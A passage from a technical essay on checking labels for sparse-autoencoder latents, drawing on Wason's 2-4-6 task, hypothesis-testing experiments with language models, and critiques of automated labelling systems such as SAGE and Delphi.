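where $v_1$ is the direction for a cue such as "wait", which is the same in every trace. The second part, $g$, stands for everything that varies between traces, such as the wording and the way each solution breaks into steps. It is a random mixture of many other directions. The SAE has a latent for each direction, and it chooses activations that reconstruct $h$ closely while paying a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of activation. If the directions are all at right angles and $x_i$ is the amount of $h$ along direction $i$, the best activation has the same sign as $x_i$ and the size

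$$|z_i| = \max\left(|x_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

Every amount shrinks by $\lambda/2$, and anything smaller than that disappears. (This version allows negative activations, unlike the SAEs described earlier.)

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The cue drops from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. The varied part has the same total size on average, but if it is spread over 100 directions, a typical amount along each is only 0.1, less than the 0.2 that the penalty removes.

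| Part of the activity | Squared size kept |
|---|---|
| Cue, one direction | 64% |
| Varied content over 4 directions | 50% |
| Varied content over 25 directions | 15% |
| Varied content over 100 directions | 1% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations instead of using a penalty.

The argument shows that sparsity favours whatever stays constant, which need not be a word. If the model had one direction for backtracking that stayed the same however the trace expressed it, that direction could take the place of $v_1$, and the SAE would keep it just as easily. The calculation assumes that no such direction exists, and the experiments are meant to test that assumption. Ma and colleagues present their model as a simplified one that serves as motivation.

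They also limit their conclusion to single latents that researchers select by comparing reasoning with other text. Their results don't rule out that some latents respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, that information about reasoning is spread over many latents, or that the model encodes it in a way that no single direction captures.

A set of narrow latents could together represent reasoning even if each one failed the paraphrase test. One might fire on "I need to subtract", another on "subtraction is the right step" and a third on "take one away". To check for this, a tester could train a simple classifier on the activations of all the latents for some wordings, then run it on new wordings, passages without the usual cues, and look-alikes. If the classifier still recognised the reasoning, the SAE would have kept the information, even though no single latent should be labelled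 as reasoning on its own.

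## Do testers look outside their own hypothesis? The number-rule experiments

Many of the most useful prompts in earlier sections, such as the harmless typo in a comment or the sentence about Alcatraz, fall just outside what the label describes. The researchers who proposed the labels don't report trying them. Psychologists have studied this kind of omission since 1960 with a number game. Computer scientists have recently repeated the game with language models, which now write many of the labels and tests.

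### The 2, 4, 6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and Wason told them whether it fit. He asked them to use as few sets as possible and to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

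Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong and one never announced a rule. By the end, 21 had found the correct rule. Wason compared each set of numbers with the student's written reasons and calculated the ratio of sets that conflicted with those reasons to sets that agreed with them.

| Announcement | Result | Students | Tests outside the hypothesis per test inside it |
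|---|---|---|---|
| First | right | 6 | 1.79 |
| First | wrong | 22 | 0.24 |
| Second | right | 10 | 0.50 |
| Second | wrong | 9 | 0.19 |

Of the 22 students who were wrong at first, 15 had not tried a single set outside their hypothesis. The 22 also stopped sooner, after 3.7 sets on average, compared with 8.0 for the six who were right. The request to use few sets may have encouraged this. The difference between the two groups at the second announcement fell just short of statistical significance.

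### Why 8, 10, 12 can't expose the error

The records of two students show what the ratio means in practice:

| Sets tried, in order | First announcement |
|---|---|
| 12 24 36; 8 10 12; 2 6 10; 6 4 2; 2 6 8; 8 54 98; 1 17 23; 1 18 23; 1 2 3 | ascending numbers (right) |
| 8 10 12; 14 16 18; 20 22 24; 1 3 5 | add two each time (wrong) |

Both students tried 8, 10, 12. The hypothesis "add two each time" covers every set of the form $a,\ a+2,\ a+4$. Since $a < a+2 < a+4$ for any $a$, every such set also fits the real rule. The second student could have kept testing such sets forever, and the answer would always have been yes.

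The first student's 2, 6, 10 was more useful because it breaks "add two each time" but still fits the rule. Her 6, 4, 2 also breaks "add two each time", but the answer was no, as that hypothesis predicts. To refute a hypothesis that is too narrow, a tester needs to find a sequence that fits the rule but not the hypothesis.

After hearing that her rule was wrong, the second student tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99 and announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two. She then announced that neighbouring numbers always differed by the same amount, which is almost the same rule in new words. Wason saw three students do this. A new label for a latent is useful only if it predicts a different result for at least one input, so someone who replaces "dogs" with "references to canines" makes the same mistake.

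Twenty-one students eventually found the rule, but Wason told students when they were wrong. Nobody can do that for a person who labels a latent, so the more relevant figure is the 6 out of 29 who found the rule without being corrected.

### In defence of positive tests

Psychologists often call this behaviour confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha argue that testing cases where you expect a yes is a generally sensible habit, and that the task was designed to make it fail. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", then "add two each time" would have been too broad. A student could have exposed the error by testing 1, 3, 5, which fits the hypothesis but not the rule. No set outside the hypothesis would have revealed it.

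Latents fire rarely, so positive tests suit them well unless the label is too narrow. A label based on the texts that activate a latent most strongly may be too narrow, but Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi found that automatically written labels tend to be too broad.

It therefore makes sense to begin with positive tests, as long as they are varied. Once they all pass, any serious error that remains probably involves inputs the label doesn't cover, and more positive tests will add little.

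The choice between positive and negative tests also depends on which error would do more harm. Klayman and Ha compare an employer, who may worry most about hiring an incompetent person, with a doctor, who may worry most about missing an infectious disease. Someone who monitors messages with a latent labelled "threats" will worry about the threats it misses, which positive tests can find. Someone who plans to switch that latent off needs to know what else it responds to, which takes negative tests.

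### Language models on the same task

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of the task with more rules. Each game began with three numbers that fit four possible rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 are all odd, include both signs, include a multiple of 3 and have the largest number in the middle. The model then alternated between stating its current guess and testing three new numbers, for 45 rounds. Each of eleven models played 80 games, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they played both with and without written reasoning.

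With only the basic instructions, all eleven tested inside their current guess more often than outside it, running 0.14 to 0.72 outside tests for every inside test. They solved 6% to 73% of the games, and those that tested outside more often tended to solve more.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions from research on people. One told the model to pick a feature of the previous set and test a set with the opposite feature, which is close to asking for a minimal pair. The other asked the model to find two rules, one for sets called DAX, which fit the hidden rule, and one for sets called MED, which don't. These are the average success rates, calculated from the published results for each model:

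| Instruction | Six models with reasoning | Five without | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 42% | 19% | 32% |
| Consider opposites | 55% | 25% | 41% |
| Find two rules | 57% | 13% | 37% |

The paper's headline rise from 42% to 56% matches the average for the six models with reasoning over the two instructions. For all eleven models, the same average rises from about 32% to 39%. Asking for two rules made the models without reasoning do worse.

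These success rates are generous because a game counts as solved if any of the model's guesses was right, even one it later abandoned. Someone labelling a latent also has to recognise the right label and settle on it.

Success also depends on more than testing outside the hypothesis. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, although its outside tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14 per inside test. Presumably it drew better conclusions from its results. Some inside tests are also informative. If the hidden rule is "descending" and the model guesses "the last number is the smallest", then 3, 5, 1 fits the guess but isn't descending, so testing it refutes the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this point but keep the original measure because their hidden rules are generally broad.

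### A word game built to start too narrow

Bertolazzi and colleagues deal with that problem by drawing the starting examples from a narrower category than the hidden rule. In one of their 100 games, the examples are a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, which are all vertebrates, but the rule is "animals". A model that guesses "vertebrates" and tests more vertebrates will always get a "yes", so it needs to try something like three insects. Each game lasts up to 20 turns, and a separate copy of the same model gives the answers.

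Across twelve models, those with a larger share of positive tests tended to have lower success rates (a rank correlation of −0.78, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the games, and 27.3% of its tests were positive. Among the models not trained for reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and the best model solved 41% of the games.

A correlation across twelve models could simply mean that stronger models do everything better. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore analysed all 1,200 games together, allowing for differences between models. Running only positive tests was still associated with about 60 times lower odds of success than running no positive tests. Wrong answers from the copy acting as judge made little difference. The models chose their own tests, so this was not an experiment on testing strategy. The comparison of instructions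 by Jhaveri and colleagues comes closer to one.

Negative testing wasn't enough by itself, either. GPT-OSS-20B had an even smaller share of positive tests than GPT-5.2-Chat, at 24.2%, but solved fewer games. GPT-5.2-Chat guessed a rule about the form of the words, such as their first letter, at some point in 92% of the games it failed. The game is a poor guide to latents in this respect, because a guess about spelling is often right for a latent, as with the "coffee" latent that fired on "coffin".

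Stronger models have appeared since, so the success rates in the number and word games probably underestimate what current models can do. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests some of the newer models on a related task, in which a model runs experiments to work out the physical laws of an artificial world. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed about half of the worlds and designed more informative experiments than their predecessors. But some models may still commit to a hypothesis too soon. One gained less than Claude Opus 4.7 from additional rounds of experiments, apparently because it settled on a law early and then adjusted the law's parameters instead of reconsidering it. The benchmark doesn't count tests inside and outside the hypothesis, so it can't show how much the newer models favour positive tests.

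### A wrong label that passes six tests

Take an invented latent that fires on instructions of every kind. Recipes activate it most strongly, so its top 20 texts are all recipes, and someone labels it "recipes". A tester then writes six prompts:

| Prompt | "recipes" predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whisk two eggs, then fold in the flour | fires | fires |
| Simmer the lentils for twenty minutes | fires | fires |
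| Chop the onions and fry them in butter | fires | fires |
| Bake the loaf until the crust is golden | fires | fires |
| The election results came in after midnight | silent | silent |
| Her grandmother was born in Lisbon | silent | silent |

All six results confirm the label. The four cooking prompts correspond to 8, 10, 12, since each is also an instruction. The last two prompts correspond to 6, 4, 2. They are outside the label, but the latent doesn't fire on them either, so they can't show that the label is too narrow.

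The cooking prompts have at least two features in common: they mention food and they tell the reader to do something. The tester can remove one at a time:

| Prompt | Food | Instruction | "recipes" predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen the bolts, then lift off the wheel | no | yes | silent | fires |
| The soup was salty and the bread was stale | yes | no | silent | silent |

The wheel sentence refutes "recipes", and the soup sentence rules out "food" as a replacement. But the tester might now choose "instructions for manual work", which fits all eight prompts but is still too narrow. This is like moving from "add two each time" to "equal steps". A prompt such as "Subtract 3 from both sides of the equation" would expose the error.

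### How latents differ from number rules

In the number game, even careless negative tests have a good chance of exposing a wrong hypothesis. Three different numbers in random order are increasing one time in six, so ten random sets have an 84% chance of including at least one increasing set, and most increasing sets break "add two each time".

Random tests outside the hypothesis are much less likely to expose an error with a latent than with the number rule. Suppose that a latent fires on 0.13% of tokens, the share of Arabic script in the data of Bricken and colleagues, and that a label which is too narrow covers half of those tokens. Only about one in 1,500 tokens outside the label then activates the latent. Ten random ones would expose the error less than 1% of the time, and it would take more than a thousand to have an even chance. A useful negative test therefore has to use text that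 the label excludes but a plausible broader label would cover.

But people who test latents can also do something that Wason's students couldn't: they can search a body of text for places where the latent fires and check whether the label covers them. In this example, a single random place where the latent fires has an even chance of exposing the error. Klayman and Ha treat such checks as the other half of positive testing, and their analysis gives the size of the advantage. If $t$ is the share of inputs that have the property and $h$ is the share that the hypothesis covers, then a random input with the property is

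$$\frac{1-h}{t}$$

times as likely to reveal an omission as a random input outside the hypothesis. Here that is about 770 times. The top 20 texts don't count for this purpose, because whoever wrote the label fitted it to them.

Activations are also graded, while the answers in the game are only yes or no. If recipes reach an activation of 8, the wheel sentence 3 and the election sentence 0, the tester might next try more sentences like the wheel one, even if 3 is below the threshold for firing. But a tester who likes the label could dismiss the 3 as nearly silent, so it's better to set the threshold before measuring.

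Finally, Wason promised his students a simple rule. The firing set of a latent may have no simple description, in which case even the best short label will have exceptions. Klayman and Ha extend their analysis to such cases. Let $z$ be the chance, in the tester's own estimate, that a certain kind of test will contradict the label, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that it would contradict even the best possible label. The expected change in the tester's confidence is proportional to

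$$z - \varepsilon$$

so the tester should choose the kind of test for which this difference is largest. For example, if positive tests would contradict the current label 10% of the time and the best label 8% of the time, the difference is only 2 points. If the figures for close negatives are 25% and 5%, the difference is 20 points, and close negatives are the better choice. A single exception no longer settles the matter in this situation, so it's more useful to compare the error rates of rival labels.

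### Remedies with some experimental evidence

Changing one feature to its opposite has the best evidence. In the study by Jhaveri and colleagues, this strategy raised average success for models with and without reasoning, though by only about 6 points for those without. They also tested it in a game where the model must work out which objects switch on a machine. It raised success in the game by about 9 points for models with reasoning and made almost no difference for the others. To apply the strategy to a latent, a tester lists what the activating texts have in common and removes one feature at a time, as with the wheel and the soup.

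Training can make the habit more lasting. After Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on tests it had written while following the opposites instruction, it solved 64% of the number games without that instruction, up from 41%. Its success rate in the object game rose from 57% to 77%.

Looking for two rules has a more mixed record. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues in which people did much better at the original task when the answers were "DAX" and "MED" instead of yes and no. The participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated MED as a second rule and ran positive tests of it. Among language models, the method helped only those with reasoning. A tester could apply it by writing a second label for the near misses that don't activate the latent, such as "food without instructions", then looking for a text that fits this label but does activate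 the latent.

The evidence for writing down rival labels first is less direct. In a smaller experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models with reasoning a list of possible rules that fit the starting numbers and told them that all were equally likely. Under the basic instructions, the models ran 0.55 to 1.00 outside tests per inside test, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 in the main experiment. Their success rates were 69% to 79%, compared with 21% to 41%, but much of that gain may come from the format, because a model with five guesses at twelve possible rules could name the right one 42% of the time by luck.

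The increase in outside tests is more relevant, although the two experiments used different games. A tester who writes their own list of labels may also leave out the right one, which wasn't a risk for the models. I still expect rival labels to help with latents, because they show which of the many inputs outside the label are worth trying. For example, listing "recipes", "food" and "instructions" leads directly to the wheel and soup sentences.

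### Advice that these experiments did not test

Wason's students wrote down a reason for every set, and the language models in both studies stated a hypothesis before testing it. Most of the students and many of the models still tested mainly examples that fit their hypotheses, so keeping a record isn't enough to prevent this. None of the studies compares testers who record their predictions with testers who don't. The better reason to record predictions before measuring is that it stops a tester from deciding afterwards that the wheel sentence loosely counts as a recipe.

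A prompt writer who hasn't seen the label can't limit the prompts to it. But with no information about the latent, they would mostly write sentences that don't activate it. Showing them the texts that activate it most may not help much, because they could arrive at the same narrow hypothesis. Wason's students worked separately from the same three numbers, and "increasing intervals of two" was by far their most common first announcement. Showing the writer texts that activate the latent at different strengths would probably be better.

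Klayman and Ha's calculation strongly supports drawing prompts from ordinary text when the label is too narrow, provided the tester samples places where the latent fires. If the label misses 10% of those places, a random sample of thirty will include at least one that the label misses 96% of the time. This sampling can't reveal a label that is too broad, because it never includes inputs where the latent doesn't fire. Two natural passages usually differ in many ways, so the tester still needs a minimal pair to find which difference matters.

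Reporting every prompt doesn't improve the tests, but it lets other people see what is missing. Wason could calculate how often his students tested outside their hypotheses only because they had recorded every set. Similarly, a reader who sees all six original prompts for the "recipes" latent can notice that none is an instruction about something other than food. If the tester writes twenty prompts and publishes only the ten that agree with the label, a latent that follows the label half the time will appear to follow it perfectly.

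## Test prompts written by language models

A person can write a few dozen prompts for one latent, but SAEs have thousands or millions of latents, so researchers have begun using language models to write the prompts. Language models also tend to choose prompts that fit their own guess, as the number games showed, so the results depend heavily on which kinds of prompts they are asked to write.

### GPT-4's counterexamples

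In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label single neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron and described what they had in common. A model then used only this label to guess the neuron's activation at each token of a text. The label's score was the correlation between these guesses and the true activations.

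OpenAI's team noticed that GPT-4's labels for neurons were too broad. One remedy was to have GPT-4 think up possible counterexamples to a label, then revise the label based on the neuron's activations on them. In its summary of the project, OpenAI reports that this raised the scores. But the vast majority of the labels still scored poorly, and GPT-4's labels were worse than people's.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests these labels by comparing the strings a neuron activates on with the strings the label describes. This is easiest for a label like "years between 2000 and 2003", where 1999 and 2004 are obvious close negatives. For most labels, someone has to find or write them.

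### Why random negatives favour broad labels

In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described a cheaper score called detection. A language model is given a label and a mixture of passages, and it predicts which passages activate the latent. The passages come from 50 that activate it at various strengths and 20 random ones that don't. EleutherAI warns that random passages are a weak test of whether a label is too broad.

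EleutherAI's example is a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose 40 of its 50 activating passages contain "don't stop" and the other 10 contain "won't stop". None of the 20 random passages contains "stop", but 15 of the 20 close negatives do, in phrases like "the bus stop". The table shows each label's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on the others. The numbers are invented.

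| Label | Random negatives | Close negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" (correct) | 100% | 100% |
| the word "stop" (too broad) | 100% | 62.5% |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 90% | 90% |

With random negatives, the broad label ties with the correct one and beats the narrow one. With close negatives, it comes last.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi get their close negatives by searching for sentences similar to the activating ones. They report that scoring labels this way exposes biases in existing labelling methods, presumably including this preference for broad labels. They also split each label into separate components and use a tree-based search to refine the labels over several rounds. Both changes improved the labels.

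EleutherAI tried a related method that takes negatives from latents whose directions are similar to the one under test. Both methods use existing text, so the negatives usually differ from the activating passages in several respects. A model that writes its own negatives can change just one attribute. In 2024, EleutherAI considered models poor at writing look-alikes, meaning text that almost contains a concept, but newer models seem better at it. Gemini 3 Pro's look-alikes repeatedly activated latents labelled as reasoning, although some of the look-alikes were doubtful.

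### SAGE: four labels and a test for each

*SAGE* turns this kind of testing into a procedure, with GPT-5 writing both the labels and the tests:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate a latent most strongly and proposes four rival labels.
2. For each label, it writes a text that should activate the latent if the label is right.
3. The system runs the text through the model under study and records the latent's activation.
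4. GPT-5 compares the activation with the prediction and chooses one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | strong activation, as predicted | keep the label |
| Reject | repeated tests fail or contradict the label | drop the label |
| Refine | the activation partly matches | change the label and write a new test |
| Refute | the activation contradicts the prediction | keep the label and try a different text |

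The name "refuted" is misleading, because a label with that status can still be accepted. When every label has reached "accept" or "reject", or the turns run out, GPT-5 reviews the evidence. It can ask for more tests in up to three rounds of review, then combines the accepted labels into a final description.

One published example is a latent from the model Qwen3-4B. (It belongs to a transcoder, as the arithmetic latents do.) Neuronpedia labeled it as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", which both fit that label, and the latent had zero activation on both, so the label is too broad. SAGE's final label is the "'t" in "can't". The latent might still represent inability, which "can't" expresses and "won't" doesn't. "She cannot come" would test this, because it keeps the meaning and removes the "'t". The paper's account of this latent doesn't mention such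 a test.

The second example is a latent in Gemma 2 2B that responds to locks in programming, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. It fired on lock constructs in Python, C++ and Java but not on "He turned the lock on the door." This look-alike sentence rules out the explanation that the latent responds to the word *lock* in any context.

However, Han and colleagues present this as an improvement on Neuronpedia's label, which describes mentions of multithreading and thread safety, especially locks. That label doesn't cover doors either, so the door sentence can't distinguish the two labels. An English sentence about programming could, such as "Two threads were waiting for the same mutex", which mentions multithreading but contains no code. The latent should fire on it if Neuronpedia's label is right, but not if SAGE's is, because SAGE's label is limited to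 code constructs.

### What SAGE's scores reward

Han and colleagues compared the two sets of labels on ten randomly chosen latents in each of four layers of three models, 120 in total. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the label alone, that activate the latent to more than half of its maximum on the original ten texts. Predictive accuracy is the kind of correlation that Bills and colleagues used, measured on texts that played no part in writing the label. These are averages over the four layers, calculated from the published results:

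| Model | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE's labels roughly double generative accuracy but improve predictive accuracy much less. One reason may be that generative accuracy uses only positive tests, so a label that is too narrow can get a perfect score, as "dogs" would for a latent that fires on all pets. SAGE's labels are often very specific. For example, one names the word "terrestrial" where Neuronpedia's label describes land-based contexts. A model given SAGE's label will put that word in every sentence, so the latent will probably fire whether or not it also responds to other words.

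The rule for accepting a label has the same weakness, because a label passes when the text written to fit it activates the latent. Repeated tests also make a label that is too broad more likely to pass. If only half of the texts that fit a label activate the latent, at least one of three such texts will do so 88% of the time. To guard against this, SAGE's instructions call for a negative control among the four starting labels and two or three tests of each label. The "won't" and door tests show that SAGE does run useful negative tests, but a label can be accepted without passing one.

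### An agent that tries to break its own label

In a LessWrong post about a project from the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an agent with a wider range of tests. They first checked the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, had generated for 50 latents in Gemma 2 2B. Delphi gives a language model some activating examples, and the model produces a label in a single pass, without any new tests.

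By their criteria, 19 of the 50 labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the latent was better explained by its effect on the output. Two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a latent that responds to tokens ending in "u". The other three were unclear or too long.

Their agent, which runs on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, can write four kinds of test. One latent in the post responds to recorded evidence, and the agent used sentences about music videos to check that the word "video" alone didn't activate it. The sentences below are invented examples of each kind of test.

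| Kind of test | What the agent writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | text that the label covers | The jury watched the security video |
| Negative | text that it doesn't cover | The band released a music video |
| Contrastive pair | two texts that differ only in the attribute | As evidence, she played the video / As a joke, she played the video |
| Break test | text meant to defeat the label | The police made a video to attract recruits |

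This agent's contrastive pairs are minimal pairs, and in the break tests it is explicitly told to look for counterexamples. In principle, it should avoid most of the problems with SAGE's acceptance rule.

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared its labels with Delphi's and with labels by experts in interpretability, who could also type in their own prompts and steer the model. Fuzzing is like detection, but the scoring model judges highlighted tokens instead of whole passages. The embedding score is based on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. These are the averages for 27 latents:

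| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Latents with the best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, one pass | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent with tests | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The more freely the labeller could investigate, the lower the average score.

### Are careful labels worse, or harder to score?

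Parkhamchuk and Payne see these results as weak evidence that the latents themselves limit how good a label can be. If many latents have no clean one-sentence description, further testing can't produce one. A careful label could be less accurate, since every qualification is another claim that may be false. They also think careful labels get lower scores than they should because the scoring model, again Claude Haiku 4.5, has trouble applying them.

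One latent gives unusually clear evidence for the second explanation. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, which scored 59%, was that the latent fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date".

Detection concerns whole passages, so the two labels make different predictions only for passages that contain "thus far" or "to date" but not "so far". The human label could be wrong that much more often only if at least 38% of the test passages were of this kind and the latent did not fire on them. Random text rarely contains either phrase, so the scoring model must have misapplied the human label to many passages for which both labels make the same prediction.

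The results by type of latent also suggest that messy latents don't explain the low scores of the experts' labels. In five of the 27 latents, a single token accounts for at least half of all the activation. These should be the easiest to describe, yet the gap was the largest of any group, with human labels averaging 70.0%, compared with 91.6% for the agent and 89.5% for Delphi. Another human label scored 30.5% on detection. A label with no useful information should score near 50%, the same as guessing, so the scoring model may have been applying this one backwards.

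This makes it likely that the scores underrate the human labels, but it doesn't show that those labels are better than Delphi's. Parkhamchuk and Payne wrote the criteria that the human labels were meant to satisfy, and they give no error rates from manual tests. To settle the matter, people and several language models could apply both labels to new prompts on which the labels disagree. For the "so far" latent, they could also test a third label, "up to now":

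| Input | "the phrase *so far*" | Human label | "up to now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people have replied so far | fires | fires | fires |
| Three people have replied to date | silent | fires | fires |
| The station is so far from here | fires | fires | silent |
| Until now, three people have replied | silent | silent | fires |

An accurate label can also be hard to score if it has to cover a latent's weaker activations. The strongest activations often look clean, but Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the weaker ones, which make up over 98% of the total, were much noisier. A label that covers them needs more qualifications, which make it harder to apply as a yes-or-no rule. Someone who wants a short label could instead state the activation threshold above which it holds, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

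The near tie between the agent and Delphi is also weak evidence about whether tests help, because the agent's developers kept changing its instructions while watching the scores. Its labels became more like Delphi's because those scored well. On one latent, the agent ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then made 45 attempts at rewording its label to gain 2%. In several runs, the agent found a correct label partway through and then replaced it with a worse one. Both Delphi and the agent scored lower than a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label.

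The agent succeeded on some individual latents. For example, it correctly found that a latent Delphi had attributed to the preposition "on" responds to nouns related to television.

### Twelve prompts on each side

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, ICML, 2026) describes a system that includes negative tests in every round. One agent looks for latents that distinguish groups of prompts, such as French and German text, and a second agent labels them. For each label, the second agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 matched controls that should not. It ranks the labels on seven measures, including detection, the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts, and a language model's opinion of the label. It then revises the labels where they did worst.

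They compared a label written in one pass with up to four revisions by the same model. A revision ranked first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. This sounds like a clear improvement, but there are four revisions and only one original. If all five labels were equally good and luck decided the ranking, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The full results show how often each label won:

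| Model and layer | Latents | Original | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
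| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

With Gemini, the original label won about a fifth of the time, as expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, it won more often than any single revision. The revisions' 80% share by chance assumes that all five labels are distinct. If the revisions were nearly copies of one another, their share by chance would be closer to 50%, and the results would look better. But the model is told to write revisions that differ from earlier attempts. A fairer comparison would pick one revision in advance, such as the last, and test it against the original on prompts that weren't generated from either label.

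The clearest individual improvement is for a latent whose original label described knowledge and understanding in discussions of technology but missed that the activating texts were in French. All four revisions describe informal French about technology, and the intended positives for the top-ranked revision activated the latent much more than the controls did ($d = 2.53$, by the same measure of difference used for reasoning latents). Another revision means almost the same thing, but its controls activated the latent more than its positives did ($d = -0.72$). Each label had its own prompts, so the choice of prompts probably mattered more here than the wording of the label. Testing every label on the same prompts would remove this difference.

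The revised labels also still mention technology, perhaps only because the activating texts were about it. A prompt in informal French about cooking would show whether the topic matters, and a prompt in English about technology would show whether the language matters.

This kind of testing is cheap. The system made 13 calls to a language model per latent, which cost about $0.006 with GPT-4o mini, while Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70. Prompt quality is a more serious limit. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that models generally write less informative tests for abstract or context-dependent latents. When they tested labels for neurons in a small model trained on Python code, the label for try/except statements, which contain fixed keywords, predicted every result correctly, but the label for class definitions was right only 69% of the time.

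### Writing tests without a label

When a latent doesn't fire on a text written to fit its label, the label may be wrong or the latent may be unreliable. To separate these possibilities, Tian and colleagues left out the label and asked a language model for texts similar to those that activate the latent. In early trials, adding an automatically written label to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. They think this is because such labels can be too general and imprecise.

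Most of the latents this study tested responded reliably, although Parkhamchuk and Payne cite it as finding that most interpretable latents have poor sensitivity. Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs. On average, a latent activated on 92% to 94% of new texts in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and on 85% to 87% in those with a million. The true decline could be larger, because the researchers had already excluded latents that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own activating texts. That filter removed 51% of the latents they sampled from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest.

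Some texts failed to activate their latents because of how the model wrote them. About 30% of the texts had five or fewer tokens before the word that was supposed to activate the latent, and these texts failed more often. Eight latents with high interpretability scores did not fire on any of their new texts, and Tian and colleagues suspect that for three of them the texts began too abruptly.

A tester can use both methods on the same latent, writing one set of texts from the label and another from the activating examples:

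| Texts from the label | Texts from the examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| fire | fire | the label is correct or too narrow |
| silent | fire | the label is wrong, too broad or too vague |
| fire | silent | the label captures something that the second writer missed |
| silent | silent | the latent is unreliable, or the writer can't reproduce its pattern |

SAGE's generative accuracy uses only the first set, so a low score could be due to either the label or the latent. The sets contain no negative tests, so neither method shows whether the latent also fires on other things.

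### What a person still contributes

People still need to decide what a label covers. A model can write fifty look-alikes for "reasoning" in a minute, but one of the supposed look-alikes in the study by Ma, Liang and colleagues described a prisoner planning an escape. Activations can't show whether that counts as reasoning. The main reason to trust Tian and colleagues' result is that people checked a sample of the generated texts.

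A person may also suspect that a latent relates to the model's output rather than its input. A human expert in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study found that one latent predicts a next token related to applications. Their agent had tools for finding such effects but rarely used them, because the scores didn't reward doing so. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a score based on changing a latent and observing the output, and reports that this score can explain latents that other scores miss. But someone still has to choose that score over one that rewards descriptions of the input.

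The published descriptions of these systems also don't include factorial designs, which test every combination of the chosen attributes. Contrastive pairs change one attribute at a time, so they can't show that a latent activates only when two attributes occur together. A person can specify the four combinations of two attributes, such as whether a name in code is misspelled and whether it is undefined, and have a model write a hundred examples of each.

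Checking a sample of the prompts takes little time and makes the results easier to interpret. Suppose a model writes 200 negative tests and a latent fires on 20 of them. If someone reads 40 of the 200 at random and finds that four do contain the concept, then about 20 of the 200 probably do. Those could account for all 20 firings, so the label might be perfect. If none of the 40 contain the concept, then probably no more than about 14 of the 200 (7%) do, and at least six of the 20 firings would need another explanation.
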